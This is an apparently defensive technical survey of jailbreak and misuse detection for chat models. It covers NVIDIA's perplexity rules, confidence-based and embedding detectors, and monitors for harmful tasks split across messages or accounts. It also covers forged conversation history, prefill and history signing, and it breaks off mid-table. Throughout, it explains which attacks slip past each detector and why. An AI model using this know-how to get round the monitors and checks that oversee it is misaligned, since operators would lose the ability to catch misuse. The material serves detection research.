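This rule flags prompts that are long and fluent, as many hand-written jailbreaks are. Higher perplexity lowers the score, even though NVIDIA's documentation says that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity than other prompts.

The documentation doesn't give the unit of length. Lengths in the table below are in characters, which is what Python's `len` function counts in a string. Only the length of the bread request is real; the other lengths and all the perplexities are invented.

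| Prompt | Length | Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a deposit | 90 | 30 | 3 | No |
| Bread request with a blank step | 125 | 25 | 5 | No |
| One clause of a lease | 900 | 12 | 75 | No |
| Whole lease with blanks | 9,000 | 12 | 750 | Yes |

The rule flags the whole lease because it is long and its legal phrases are predictable. At a perplexity of 12, any text longer than about 1,080 characters, or roughly 180 words, exceeds the threshold. The blanks hardly matter, since a completed lease of the same length and perplexity would get the same score. A harmful request as short as the bread request, at 125 characters, would almost always pass, because the rule would flag it only if its perplexity were below 1.4.

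NVIDIA set the threshold using jailbreaks from several public datasets, with legitimate prompts from the same sources and 1,000 more from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions. The scores were distributed as follows:

| | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

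The threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks. A few very high scores pull that mean well above the median, so the rule catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.44%. The likelihood ratio is 31.19/7.44, or about 4.2, so a flag from this rule is weak evidence of a jailbreak. NVIDIA also measured these rates on the same data it had used to set the threshold.

A different threshold would not solve the problem. Lowering it to 47.32 would catch half of the jailbreaks but flag between 7.44% and 25% of the other prompts. Raising it enough to avoid flagging most legitimate texts would miss most of the jailbreaks, and the highest-scoring prompt is not a jailbreak.

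NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system messages, which are often long, fluent and full of instructions. It considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering and for applications that answer from retrieved documents. The rule is less suited to a service where people paste in whole leases. NVIDIA also warns that both rules are intended for English and produce significantly more false positives on other text, including code. A programmer who asks for help with an unfinished function could therefore trigger them just because the prompt contains code.

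The second rule targets GCG and similar attacks. It applies only to prompts of more than 20 words and computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately, so that a fluent middle can't lower the score of a nonsensical suffix. It flags the prompt if either value is above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that the rule detected 49 of 50 prompts with GCG prefixes or suffixes, with a false-positive rate of 0.04% on the same legitimate prompts as before.

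The likelihood ratio is about 2,450, compared with 4.2 for the first rule. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the rule was bound to catch about 98% of them. It is unknown how many other GCG prompts it would catch. The low false-positive rate is more informative, because NVIDIA did not use the legitimate prompts to set the threshold. The rule would not flag a fluent completion request, whether or not its content was harmful.

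Both rules require running GPT-2-large for each check. In NVIDIA's timing tests, with the detector on its own local server, a check took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. If the detector is unavailable, NeMo Guardrails allows the prompt and returns no error to the application, so an operator who doesn't monitor the detector separately could lose the protection without noticing.

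### Why fluent templates get past perplexity

Chen and colleagues tested perplexity on a wider range of attacks against six open chat models from 2023, treating higher perplexity as more suspicious. Perplexity detected GCG attacks with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.99.

It did much worse on 28 kinds of hand-written attack, which the researchers sorted into two families. The average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, about chance, for prompts that set the model's instruction-following against its safety training. It was about 0.68 for prompts in an unusual form that safety training did not cover.

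These averages combine very different results. Against the smaller Llama 2 model, perplexity had an AUC above 0.9 for 13 of the 28 kinds of attack and below 0.01 for six others. The highest value, 0.999, was for text in a simple letter-substitution code, to which a language model assigns a very low probability. An AUC below 0.01 means that perplexity separates attacks from ordinary prompts almost perfectly but ranks them backwards. Chen and colleagues call this "reverse detection" and suggest it happens because hand-written attacks have low perplexity while ordinary prompts have fairly high perplexity.

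They found the same reversal for an attack called Cipher, with an AUC between 0.007 and 0.027 across the six models. They attribute Cipher's low perplexity to its fixed format and worked examples. Partly filled-in forms and procedures also have a fixed format, so harmful completion requests may well have lower perplexity than harmless prompts, although nobody seems to have measured this.

A rule that flagged low perplexity instead would catch these attacks but miss GCG. NVIDIA's two rules in effect cover both cases, since one flags long, fluent prompts and the other flags nonsense at either end of a prompt. But low perplexity is suspicious only if the legitimate prompts in the test have higher perplexity. Chen and colleagues drew their legitimate prompts from chatbot conversations, reasoning problems and language-understanding tasks. If they had used leases and standard forms, the perplexity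 of those prompts would be low as well, and much of the difference might disappear.

Chen and colleagues propose another signal, which comes from the start of the model's reply. Their detector adds a short instruction to the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant", and takes the probability of the most likely first token:

$$P_1 = \max_v \; \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right)_v$$

Here $z$ contains the model's raw scores for each possible token $v$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that spreads the probabilities out when it is above 1, which helps with models that give almost all the probability to one first token for every prompt. The detector flags a prompt if $P_1$ is low, because a jailbreak is expected to split the probability between complying and refusing, while the response to an ordinary prompt usually has an obvious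 opening.

The temperature can change which of two prompts gives the higher confidence. In an example from the paper, the raw scores for three tokens are 10, 9 and 1 after one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 after another. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 after the first prompt and 0.79 after the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities fall to 0.62 and 0.58. The second falls further because two other tokens have high scores after that prompt, compared with one after the first.

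On the two families of hand-written attacks, this method had average AUCs between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model. It added two seconds to a 394-second test run, while the perplexity check added 18. On GCG attacks, it did worse than perplexity for four of the six models. Its performance fell to about chance when the researchers simulated an attacker with full knowledge of both the model and the detector.

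Blanks could make this method less reliable. A reply to the bread request might begin with the missing step, the whole recipe or a short introduction, so the model's confidence in any one first token could be low even though the request is harmless. Chen and colleagues give no separate results for fill-in tasks.

### NVIDIA's embedding detector

NeMo Guardrails also offers a trained classifier, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*. According to its model card, an encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. A random forest then classifies the embedding and returns a yes-or-no label with a confidence score. Embeddings reflect subject matter as well as form, so in principle this detector could distinguish the bread recipe from a harmful text with the same format, which counting blanks can't do.

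NVIDIA tested the detector on JailbreakHub, a public collection of prompts from online communities and other sources. It reports that the detector caught 95.65% of jailbreak prompts, with a false-positive rate of 0.42%. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, is 0.96.

The table compares these figures with those of the other detectors that make a yes-or-no decision. Hawkins and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but their accuracy of 98.4% and detection rate of 98.3% imply a rate of about 1.6%.

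| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | Several public datasets | 31.19% | 7.44% | 4.2 |
| NVIDIA, prefix and suffix perplexity | 50 GCG attacks and the same legitimate prompts | 98% | 0.04% | 2,450 |
| NVIDIA, embedding and random forest | JailbreakHub | 95.65% | 0.42% | 228 |
| Hawkins and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT | Two public collections | 98.3% | About 1.6% | About 60 |
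| Nguyen and colleagues, random forest on rated features | 281 student messages | 82% | 7.7% | 10.6 |

The embedding detector has three times the detection rate of the length rule and about one-eighteenth of the false positives, but the test sets differ, and none of these figures may hold on another service's traffic. The table shows most clearly that the perplexity rules are specialised. The suffix rule has by far the highest ratio, but only for an attack that completion requests don't resemble.

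According to the model card, false positives and misses occur on less than 1% of the examples, which seems to contradict the miss rate of 4.35%. The first figure may be a share of all prompts and the second a share of jailbreaks. JailbreakHub comes from the same research project as most of Hawkins and colleagues' data, which contained 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. If NVIDIA's copy had the same make-up, the detector missed about 61 jailbreaks and flagged about 58 legitimate prompts, for a combined error rate of 0.8% of all prompts.

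The training data raises a more serious doubt. NVIDIA combined the 520 entries of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, with two sets that mix jailbreaks and benign prompts. The card lists 6,387 entries for one of these, WildJailbreak, a small fraction of the published dataset. It also lists exactly 666 jailbreaks for each mixed set, which suggests that the two may share the same prompts. NVIDIA says it removed duplicates from the training data, but the card doesn't mention checking for prompts that also appear in JailbreakHub. If there was an overlap, the detector may have recognised some of the test prompts from training, which is one way detectors can learn the quirks of a dataset.

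## Long procedures with missing steps

Counting blanks is a particularly limited way to assess a partial procedure, which is a sequence of steps with one or more missing or unfinished. The detector gives the same result whichever step is missing, although one step may matter far more than another.

The bread request in the previous section is a small partial procedure that lacks a whole action. A short blank, as in "Bake at ___ degrees", omits only a value within a step. A troubleshooting question, such as "I followed these four steps and my loaf came out flat. Why?", also supplies steps, but the user thinks the list is complete and wants a diagnosis. Someone who asks "How do I bake bread?" supplies no steps and wants the whole procedure. Answers to these different requests can disclose some of the same information. If the baker with the flat loaf forgot to let the dough rise, the diagnosis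 supplies the missing step, and a detector that looked only for gaps would not detect this.

### Signals in a partial procedure

Software can count numbered steps with a simple rule, but many people write procedures as prose. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on judging replies, has a language model copy out the steps of a reply word for word and classify the reply as an ordered procedure, an unordered list or neither. A detector could do the same with a prompt. If $n$ steps are present and $m$ are missing, the missing share is $m/(n+m)$, which is a quarter for the bread request. When a text breaks off, the share is unknown because nothing shows how many steps should follow.

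The specificity of the requested step is harder to measure. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning by models, separates sentences that announce or organise steps from sentences that supply the knowledge. In a bread recipe, "The third stage is the rise" announces a step, and "Leave the dough somewhere warm until it has doubled" supplies the knowledge. A prompt that asks for exact quantities and times is asking for knowledge. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) similarly instructs a judging model to treat requests for detailed or step-by-step harmful methods as higher risk unless they state a clear safety purpose.

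The supplied steps may also identify a restricted subject, one on which the developer trained the model to withhold details. A classifier can often recognise the subject if the steps name particular materials or tools, but it has much less evidence if the only steps are ones like "weigh the ingredients" and "label the container", which fit thousands of procedures.

The last signal is whether the missing step is the one that makes the procedure work. *PizzaCommonSense* (2024), a study of how well models follow recipes, represents each instruction by its input, action and output, so that one step's output can be the next step's input. A gap would then look important if a later step needed something that no earlier step had produced. This test would miss the gap in the bread recipe, because kneading produces dough and the oven takes dough, so the chain looks complete even though the loaf will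 be flat. Detecting that gap would require some knowledge of baking.

### Why the risk lies in what the completion adds

The user already has the steps in the prompt. They may be public, or wrong, and a model that merely repeats them gives the user no new information, however dangerous the subject. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) expresses this idea as a reduction in the asker's uncertainty:

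$$I = \mathcal{H}(p) - \mathcal{H}(p \mid \text{replies})$$

Here $p$ is what the asker believes about the forbidden answers, and $\mathcal{H}$ measures her uncertainty using a form of entropy restricted to those answers. Suppose a customer knows every ingredient of a restaurant chain's secret sauce except one, and thinks eight candidates are equally likely, so her uncertainty is three bits. A reply that names the missing ingredient removes all three bits, but listing the ingredients she already knows removes none.

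The next premise is that a completion matters less if the user could easily get it elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the "uplift" from a well-guarded model as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of harmful tasks $T$ that an attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that a weaker, unguarded model completes alone. By this measure, a guarded model adds nothing when it fills a gap that the weaker model could have filled just as well.

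One missing step can matter more than all the supplied steps together, though this isn't necessarily typical. Research on recipes shows that some missing steps are easier to predict than others. *Zero-Shot Anticipation for Instructional Activities* (2018) found that a model predicted the opening and closing steps of recipes relatively well, because many recipes begin by heating the oven and end with seasoning. *Reading Between the Lines* (2020) trained models to handle missing steps and found that this helped more with recipes than with stories, since recipe steps depend more on their neighbours. However, one of the steps its model filled in was too generic to be much use.

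The weakest premise is that the steps already in the prompt contribute nothing to the harm. A user may doubt those steps, and a model that fills the gap without comment can make them seem trustworthy. A model that corrects an earlier step also adds information outside the gap. A detector should therefore compare the whole reply with the prompt, not just the text that fills the blank. It should also consider whether the new text is correct, because entropy falls just as far when a user becomes certain of a wrong answer.

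### Three procedures with one step removed

Three harmless procedures show how the signals can mislead. Each has four steps, with the third removed.

| | Bread recipe | Protocol for a small acid spill | Software installation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied steps | Mix, knead, bake | Warn people nearby, put on gloves and goggles, collect the residue as waste | Download the installer, run it, restart the computer |
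| Missing step | Let the dough rise | Neutralise the acid with sodium bicarbonate | Enter the licence key |
| Share missing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Subject | Cooking | Hazardous chemicals | Software |
| Result without the step | A flat loaf | Residue that is still acidic | A program that stays locked |

The step counts are identical, and every missing step is necessary to its procedure. But the step missing from the bread recipe is in any cookbook, so the completion adds almost nothing. A detector that measured only how much a procedure depends on the missing step would flag the recipe, because it would ignore how little the user gains from being told that step.

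The laboratory protocol is the most likely to cause a false positive, because its supplied steps mention acid and protective equipment. Filling in the missing steps makes the user safer, but a detector that relied on the subject could withhold the answer from someone who needs to clean up a spill.

A model could fill the gap in the installation guide with "Enter the licence key from your confirmation email", which is harmless, or with a working key that belongs to someone else, which would be the only valuable line in the guide. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish them. A restricted procedure can have the same structure, with ordinary preparation in the supplied steps and the sensitive knowledge in the gap.

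### Judging the gap before or after the model fills it

One way to judge a gap is to infer from the supplied steps what belongs there. *DoubtProbe* (2026) was not designed for gaps, but it does judge requests before the model answers. It reconstructs the user's request, then has a language model decide whether the original seeks practical help with wrongdoing and whether the reconstruction conceals a harmful aim. A detector for partial procedures could similarly write out the question the gap implies ("How do I neutralise this acid?") and judge that.

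The alternative is to let the model complete the procedure and classify the result before the user sees it. The service has to generate a reply to nearly every prompt anyway, so the extra computation comes from the classification and any discarded replies. The delay for users may be a bigger drawback than the extra computation, though it is often short because a missing step is often only a sentence or two.

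Inference from the supplied steps would tend to wrongly flag the acid protocol and to miss a harmful gap among generic steps. Classifying the completion avoids both errors if the classifier also reads the prompt, as exchange classifiers do in production. But the classifier may not know enough about a technical subject to tell a working step from a useless one. A harmless completion also doesn't prove that the prompt is harmless, because the model might write something vague the first time and something specific the next.

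The classifier's decision rule can be simple. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues used another model to score the output and raised an alarm when the score crossed a single calibrated threshold. This was competitive with more advanced statistical tests on mathematical reasoning and deliberate attacks.

No study appears to have compared the two methods on single prompts with a missing step. The nearest comparison concerns harmful tasks that a user splits across several messages.

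### Requests split across messages

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors, which are detectors that follow a conversation as it develops. They took 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, an earlier dataset that splits each task into three to thirteen requests that look harmless individually, and added 583 harmless tasks for comparison. The open model Gemma 4 played an assistant with tools such as email, and also wrote the tools' responses.

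The researchers recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm, as well as whether it did. An alarm was well timed if it came between the assistant's first commitment to something harmful and the action that achieved the user's goal. These are the results for six monitors, all based on Gemma 4, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Detection rate | Well-timed first alarm |
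|---|---|---|---|
| The current reply | The assistant's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| User messages and tool results so far | Whether the goal is harmful | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The same, plus the assistant's action | The assistant's action | 93.7% | 34.2% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The assistant's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
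| Quotations extracted from the conversation | The quotations | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the earlier messages raised the detection rate by about 16 percentage points over reading the current reply alone. Judging the assistant's action caught no more attacks than judging the accumulated requests, but it improved the timing of the alarms. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. If the same holds for a partial procedure, the supplied steps would be good evidence of the subject, but the completion would be better evidence of whether the user is about to obtain something harmful.

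These figures are somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same harmless conversations they used to measure false positives, and the percentages in the last two columns can come from different thresholds. Choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points on average. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the assistant refused the first harmful step. A classifier that checks completions could likewise mistake a refusal for a harmful answer.

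#### Adding up weak evidence

A cheaper monitor scores each message separately and keeps a running total. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a standard statistical method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum":

$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{r_t}{1 - r_t} - \kappa\right), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

Here $r_t$ is the risk score of turn $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose $\kappa$ is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk score of 0.1, and four turns score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The total rises to 0.8, 2.2, 3.5 and 5.3. A threshold of 5 raises an alarm at the fourth turn, although no single score reaches 0.5.

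The method fails if every message in an attack scores about the same as a harmless one, because the total then stays near zero. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) built their own CUSUM monitor, which caught only 12.11% of successful attacks. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested did far better, perhaps because a language model that reads the messages together can recognise a connection that isn't reflected in any single score. The attacks also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

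The order of events can also help detect attacks. *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor that checks conversations against a written specification, made 381 more correct detections across three datasets when it used evidence about timing, but also 20 more false positives. On two of those datasets, two ordinary guardrail classifiers used for comparison caught 54% to 68% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 11.5% to 24%.

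#### Thresholds for unfinished text

A threshold that works on complete prompts may fail on unfinished ones. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained an encoder to place harmful and harmless texts far apart, then classified each new text by whether it was closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples. They tested this detector on 896 examples, each as both a single prompt and a series of messages. The attacks replaced sensitive words with code words. They counted a conversation as flagged if the detector raised an alarm at any turn.

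| Input to the detector | Attacks missed | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 6.34% | 51.22% |
| All the user's messages so far | 4.23% | 21.95% |
| One complete prompt | 9.86% | 10.98% |

Access to earlier messages reduced both kinds of error. Given the complete prompt, the detector produced fewer false positives but missed more attacks, probably because it had only one chance to flag them. Qiu and Li also tested a logistic regression on the same embeddings. It did better on complete prompts, missing 1.23% of attacks and flagging 10.67% of harmless examples. With the same threshold, it flagged every conversation when the messages arrived one at a time. A partial procedure is also unfinished text, so an operator would be wise to set the threshold using partial procedures instead of complete ones.

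The choice of calibration data matters just as much on ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested risk-accumulating detectors on about 1,000 conversations from a public collection, after removing those with known unsafe keywords. One detector raised no false alarms at its new threshold but had flagged all 120 conversations in a smaller sample at an earlier threshold. Another flagged 11.6% or 20% of conversations, depending on which version of a benchmark the researchers used to set its threshold.

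#### Requests split across conversations or accounts

A user can also spread the steps over several conversations, and a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't connect them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. With a smaller model they had trained on the same kind of attack, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision fell when most of an attacker's prompts were harmless. They give no single false-positive rate.

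*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to attacks spread across several accounts. Its monitor scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other users and calls a language model to review a group only when enough suspicious material has accumulated. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The attacks were cybersecurity exercises that one model divided among several others, and an attack counted as detected if the monitor blocked any part of it.

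When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, the new monitor detected between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, with false-positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%. A standard monitor detected 75.0%, with a false-positive rate of 2.72%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor detected 65.8% and the standard one 55%, each with a false-positive rate of 1.47%. Real services probably have an even larger proportion of harmless traffic.

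### Long partial procedures in a single prompt

None of these experiments tested a detector on a single prompt containing a long procedure with a missing step, and no published test of that kind seems to exist. The closest work is *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), which examines whether a model itself refuses when the parts of a harmful process are scattered through a long text.

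The results for split requests may not carry over to procedures with missing steps. A conversation monitor can examine several messages and their replies, whereas a detector that reads a single prompt can examine the supplied steps but no reply. A longer prompt may not make detection much easier. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but not as it grew further.

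Without a direct test, nobody knows whether a harmful missing step is easier to detect when a prompt supplies nine steps out of ten than when it supplies three out of four. Such a test would vary the number of supplied steps separately from the importance of the missing one, using the same procedures throughout. It would also need harmless procedures of the same length on related subjects, such as laboratory safety, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the subject alone.

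## Invented conversation history and replies already begun

Pre-populated context is material that a user places before the model's reply to shape that reply. It includes earlier turns that never took place and the beginning of a reply written on the model's behalf.

Conversation history can be invented because a chat model doesn't remember a conversation from one reply to the next. Many interfaces keep no record either, so the caller (the program that sends requests to the model) has to resend the whole conversation each time. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface to its Claude models works this way by default, and developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Google's *Method*, a reference page for its Gemini models, describes a multi-turn request as the conversation history plus the latest request. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, also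 a reference page, lists earlier assistant responses among the permitted inputs.

Suppose a customer asks the restaurant chain's assistant to recommend a soup, gets the answer "minestrone" and asks how long it takes to cook. The app sends the model all three messages. If the app replaced "minestrone" with "lentil soup", the model would give the cooking time for lentil soup, and nothing in its input would show that it had recommended minestrone.

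In a typical chat app, the company's server stores the conversation and the user sends only the new message. A developer who calls the model directly controls the whole request, including the history. A website visitor may also control it if the site's chatbot accepts the history from the visitor's browser. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a survey of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites, which found that eight did not protect the history against changes.

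### Where the added text goes

Text that the model didn't write can reach it in three places.

| Place | How the model receives the text | Who can put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one user message | As part of the user's turn | Any user |
| In the history field | As an earlier assistant turn | Anyone who controls the whole request |
| At the start of the reply (prefill) | As the opening of its current answer | Anyone who controls the whole request, if the interface allows it |

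Such material can make a model more likely to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

The location of invented text determines what a detector can find out. If a user types an imaginary dialogue into a message, the chat template still marks it as part of a user turn. But the template marks an invented assistant turn in the history field as an assistant turn, so the model's input is identical to that of a real conversation with the same words. A detector that reads only this input can estimate whether the model wrote the turn, but can't confirm it. Prefill is easy to locate because it is an assistant message that comes last.

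### Signals in the text

#### Role markers in a user message

A simple rule can count the lines in a user message that begin with a label such as "User:" or "Assistant:". It will also match interviews, plays and customer-service logs.

Microsoft sells a detector with a narrower target. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists "Embedding a conversation mockup to confuse the model" as one of the four classes of user attack that the detector recognises. To meet the definition, a single user query must contain conversation turns that instruct the assistant to disregard its rules. A pasted interview has turns but no such instruction, so it doesn't meet the definition.

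It is unclear whether the detector makes this distinction reliably. Microsoft trained and tested the models in eight languages, but it gives no error rates for the category and warns that the product may flag legitimate prompts. An operator can set the detector to block prompts or only annotate them, and Microsoft suggests annotation when false positives are a problem. The example response in its documentation has a single yes-or-no result for jailbreaks, so an operator might have to read the flagged prompts to find out whether pasted dialogues triggered the detector.

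Giovanny and colleagues ran 3,249 sessions with three families of models, in which the attacks planted false premises in the conversation instead of requesting forbidden content. Established pattern-based defences wrongly flagged between 35% and 50% of the harmless sessions.

A better design also considered which channel had delivered an instruction. With it, models adopted the false premises at most 1.2% of the time, and there were no false positives. However, an exploratory test showed that this type of defence depended on recognisable wording. When the instructions lacked the usual markers, 47.7% to 49.5% succeeded, about the same as with no defence. The instructions were not mock conversations, but a detector that relies on speaker labels could fail just as abruptly.

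#### Changes of style

An invented turn may differ from the model's other turns in length, vocabulary or layout. A service could also calculate the perplexity of each assistant turn using the model that supposedly wrote it. Text that a model generated itself usually has low perplexity, so a high value would be a reason to suspect that the turn was invented.

A low value would prove little, because stock phrases and text from similar models also have low perplexity. Style can also change within a real conversation, such as when a user asks for shorter answers or switches models, or when a human agent takes over from a chatbot. Nobody seems to have published error rates for this signal on jailbreaks.

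#### An earlier turn that agrees to a forbidden request

Suppose the history contains a turn in which the cooking assistant agrees to reveal the secret sauce recipe. This is suspicious because the chain trained the assistant to decline. The service can check how unusual the agreement is by giving the model the messages before that turn many times and counting how often it agrees.

An agreement in the conversation history can be real even if the model rarely agrees to that request. Suppose the model agrees 1% of the time and 1,000 conversations contain the request. If callers invented the agreement in five of them, the model would have agreed in about ten of the other 995, so about two-thirds of all the agreements would be real. An older version of the model, or one with different instructions, may also have agreed more often.

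But this signal is useful even when the detector can't tell who wrote the turn. If the model did agree, an earlier attack may have succeeded, so the service still has a reason to examine the conversation.

### Checking who wrote each turn

A service can avoid much of this guesswork by keeping its own record of each conversation and checking the submitted history against it. If an assistant turn is not in the record, the service's model did not write it, however natural it sounds.

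#### Storing the conversation

The simplest method is to store the conversation on the server, so that the caller sends only new messages. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option to continue a conversation by giving the ID of the previous response. Anthropic added a test version of server-side conversations, called message threads, on 2 November 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so users can't rely on it to resume a conversation after a longer break.

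The model didn't necessarily write every assistant turn in a stored conversation. OpenAI lets developers create a stored conversation from items they supply. In *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*, a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, a user added a hard-coded assistant message to a stored conversation, and the server stored it like any other message. The record therefore has to include who wrote each turn as well as its text.

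*VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts, deals with invented history by adding each question and its answer to the record together, and only after the server has returned the answer. It is meant to settle disputes, including those where a user invents context to blame the server for an error. It also covers servers that alter their own records, which comparing a transcript with the server's copy can't detect.

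#### Signing the history

Alternatively, the server can sign the conversation and let the caller keep it. A standard way to do this is a message authentication code (MAC):

$$s_t = \text{MAC}_k(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_t)$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_t$ are the messages so far, and $k$ is a key that only the server has. The function turns the messages and the key into a short code, $s_t$, and changing even one letter of the messages produces a different code. The server sends $s_t$ with its reply. When the caller sends the conversation back, the server recalculates the code and compares the two. If someone has replaced "minestrone" with "lentil soup", the codes won't match, and the caller can't produce a valid one without the key.

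In the experiment by Giovanny and colleagues, a check of this general kind detected all 126 changes to stored history with each model, without false positives. This result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the software worked. Unlike most detection rates, this one should hold for attacks with unfamiliar wording, because the check doesn't depend on the wording.

#### Anthropic's signed reasoning

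Anthropic signs part of the conversation. Claude may reason before it answers, and the interface returns this reasoning to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block" with a signature. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the signature verifies that Claude generated the block.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *preserved thinking*, the signature on newer models also ties the block to the system message, the available tools and all earlier messages. If any of these have changed when the caller sends the block back, the interface returns an error unless the caller has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed.

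The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. For older accounts on Fable 5.1, the interface records mismatches but does not act on them, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. A detector could in principle use these records as a context signal.

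Anthropic introduced the check mainly to hinder distillation, according to its support article *Preserved thinking*. Distillation means training a model on another model's output, in this case without permission. The check protects the reasoning but does not certify every visible reply. Developers can still write earlier assistant turns, and a conversation without thinking blocks has no signature to verify.

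Many ordinary changes also break the signature. An app may update the time in its system message, delete an old reminder, or link to a "latest screenshot" that has since changed. Anthropic thinks the most common cause is probably software that summarises older turns to save space. A failed check therefore shows that the context changed, but not that anyone attacked the model.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a conversation is harmless. If an earlier jailbreak worked, the model really did write the harmful reply, so its signature is valid. The check can't detect an imaginary dialogue inside a user message either, because the user really did send that message.

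### Which providers reject prefill

Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which was online in 2025, recommended prefill as a powerful technique for fixing a format, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role play. The company's interface now accepts prefill only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error on the others. Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5, and the replacements it recommends don't accept prefill.

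Google has a similar restriction on at least one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A request returns an error if its last turn has the model's role, according to Google's document *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* tells developers to make sure their chat software does not attempt prefill.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's models will continue an unfinished assistant message, although the interface accepts earlier assistant messages. In the developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a user replied that they won't, but this isn't official documentation.

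Rejecting prefill blocks only one of the three places where a caller can add text. Anthropic and Google still accept conversation history supplied by the caller. The restriction also can't constrain people who run an open model themselves, because they control the chat template and can begin the reply with any text.

The restriction inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic illustrates prefill with a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The caller begins the reply with "The answer is (", so the model's first token is the letter and the reply takes one output token. Without prefill, a newer model told to answer with only the letter uses 32 tokens, because its reasoning counts towards the total. Anthropic notes that such an instruction doesn't guarantee how the reply will start, so the developer has to check it. For data in a fixed structure, developers can use a separate feature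 that forces the reply to follow a given schema.

Software can also send prefill by accident. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reports that sessions with two Claude models ran normally and then failed with an error about prefill. The user suspects the tool had put an assistant message at the end of the history. If so, a detector that treated every final assistant message as an attack would have flagged this user.

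### OpenAI's jailbreak check

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a detector in the company's guardrails library that reads the conversation as well as the latest message. The detector gives a language model up to the last 10 turns, a limit the operator can change, and the model returns a confidence score and a written reason. It looks for manipulation that builds up over several turns and leaves plainly harmful requests to a separate moderation tool.

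OpenAI tested the detector on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The table shows the results with four different models as the judge.

| Judging model | AUC | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 95% detection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 99.9% | 3.0 seconds |
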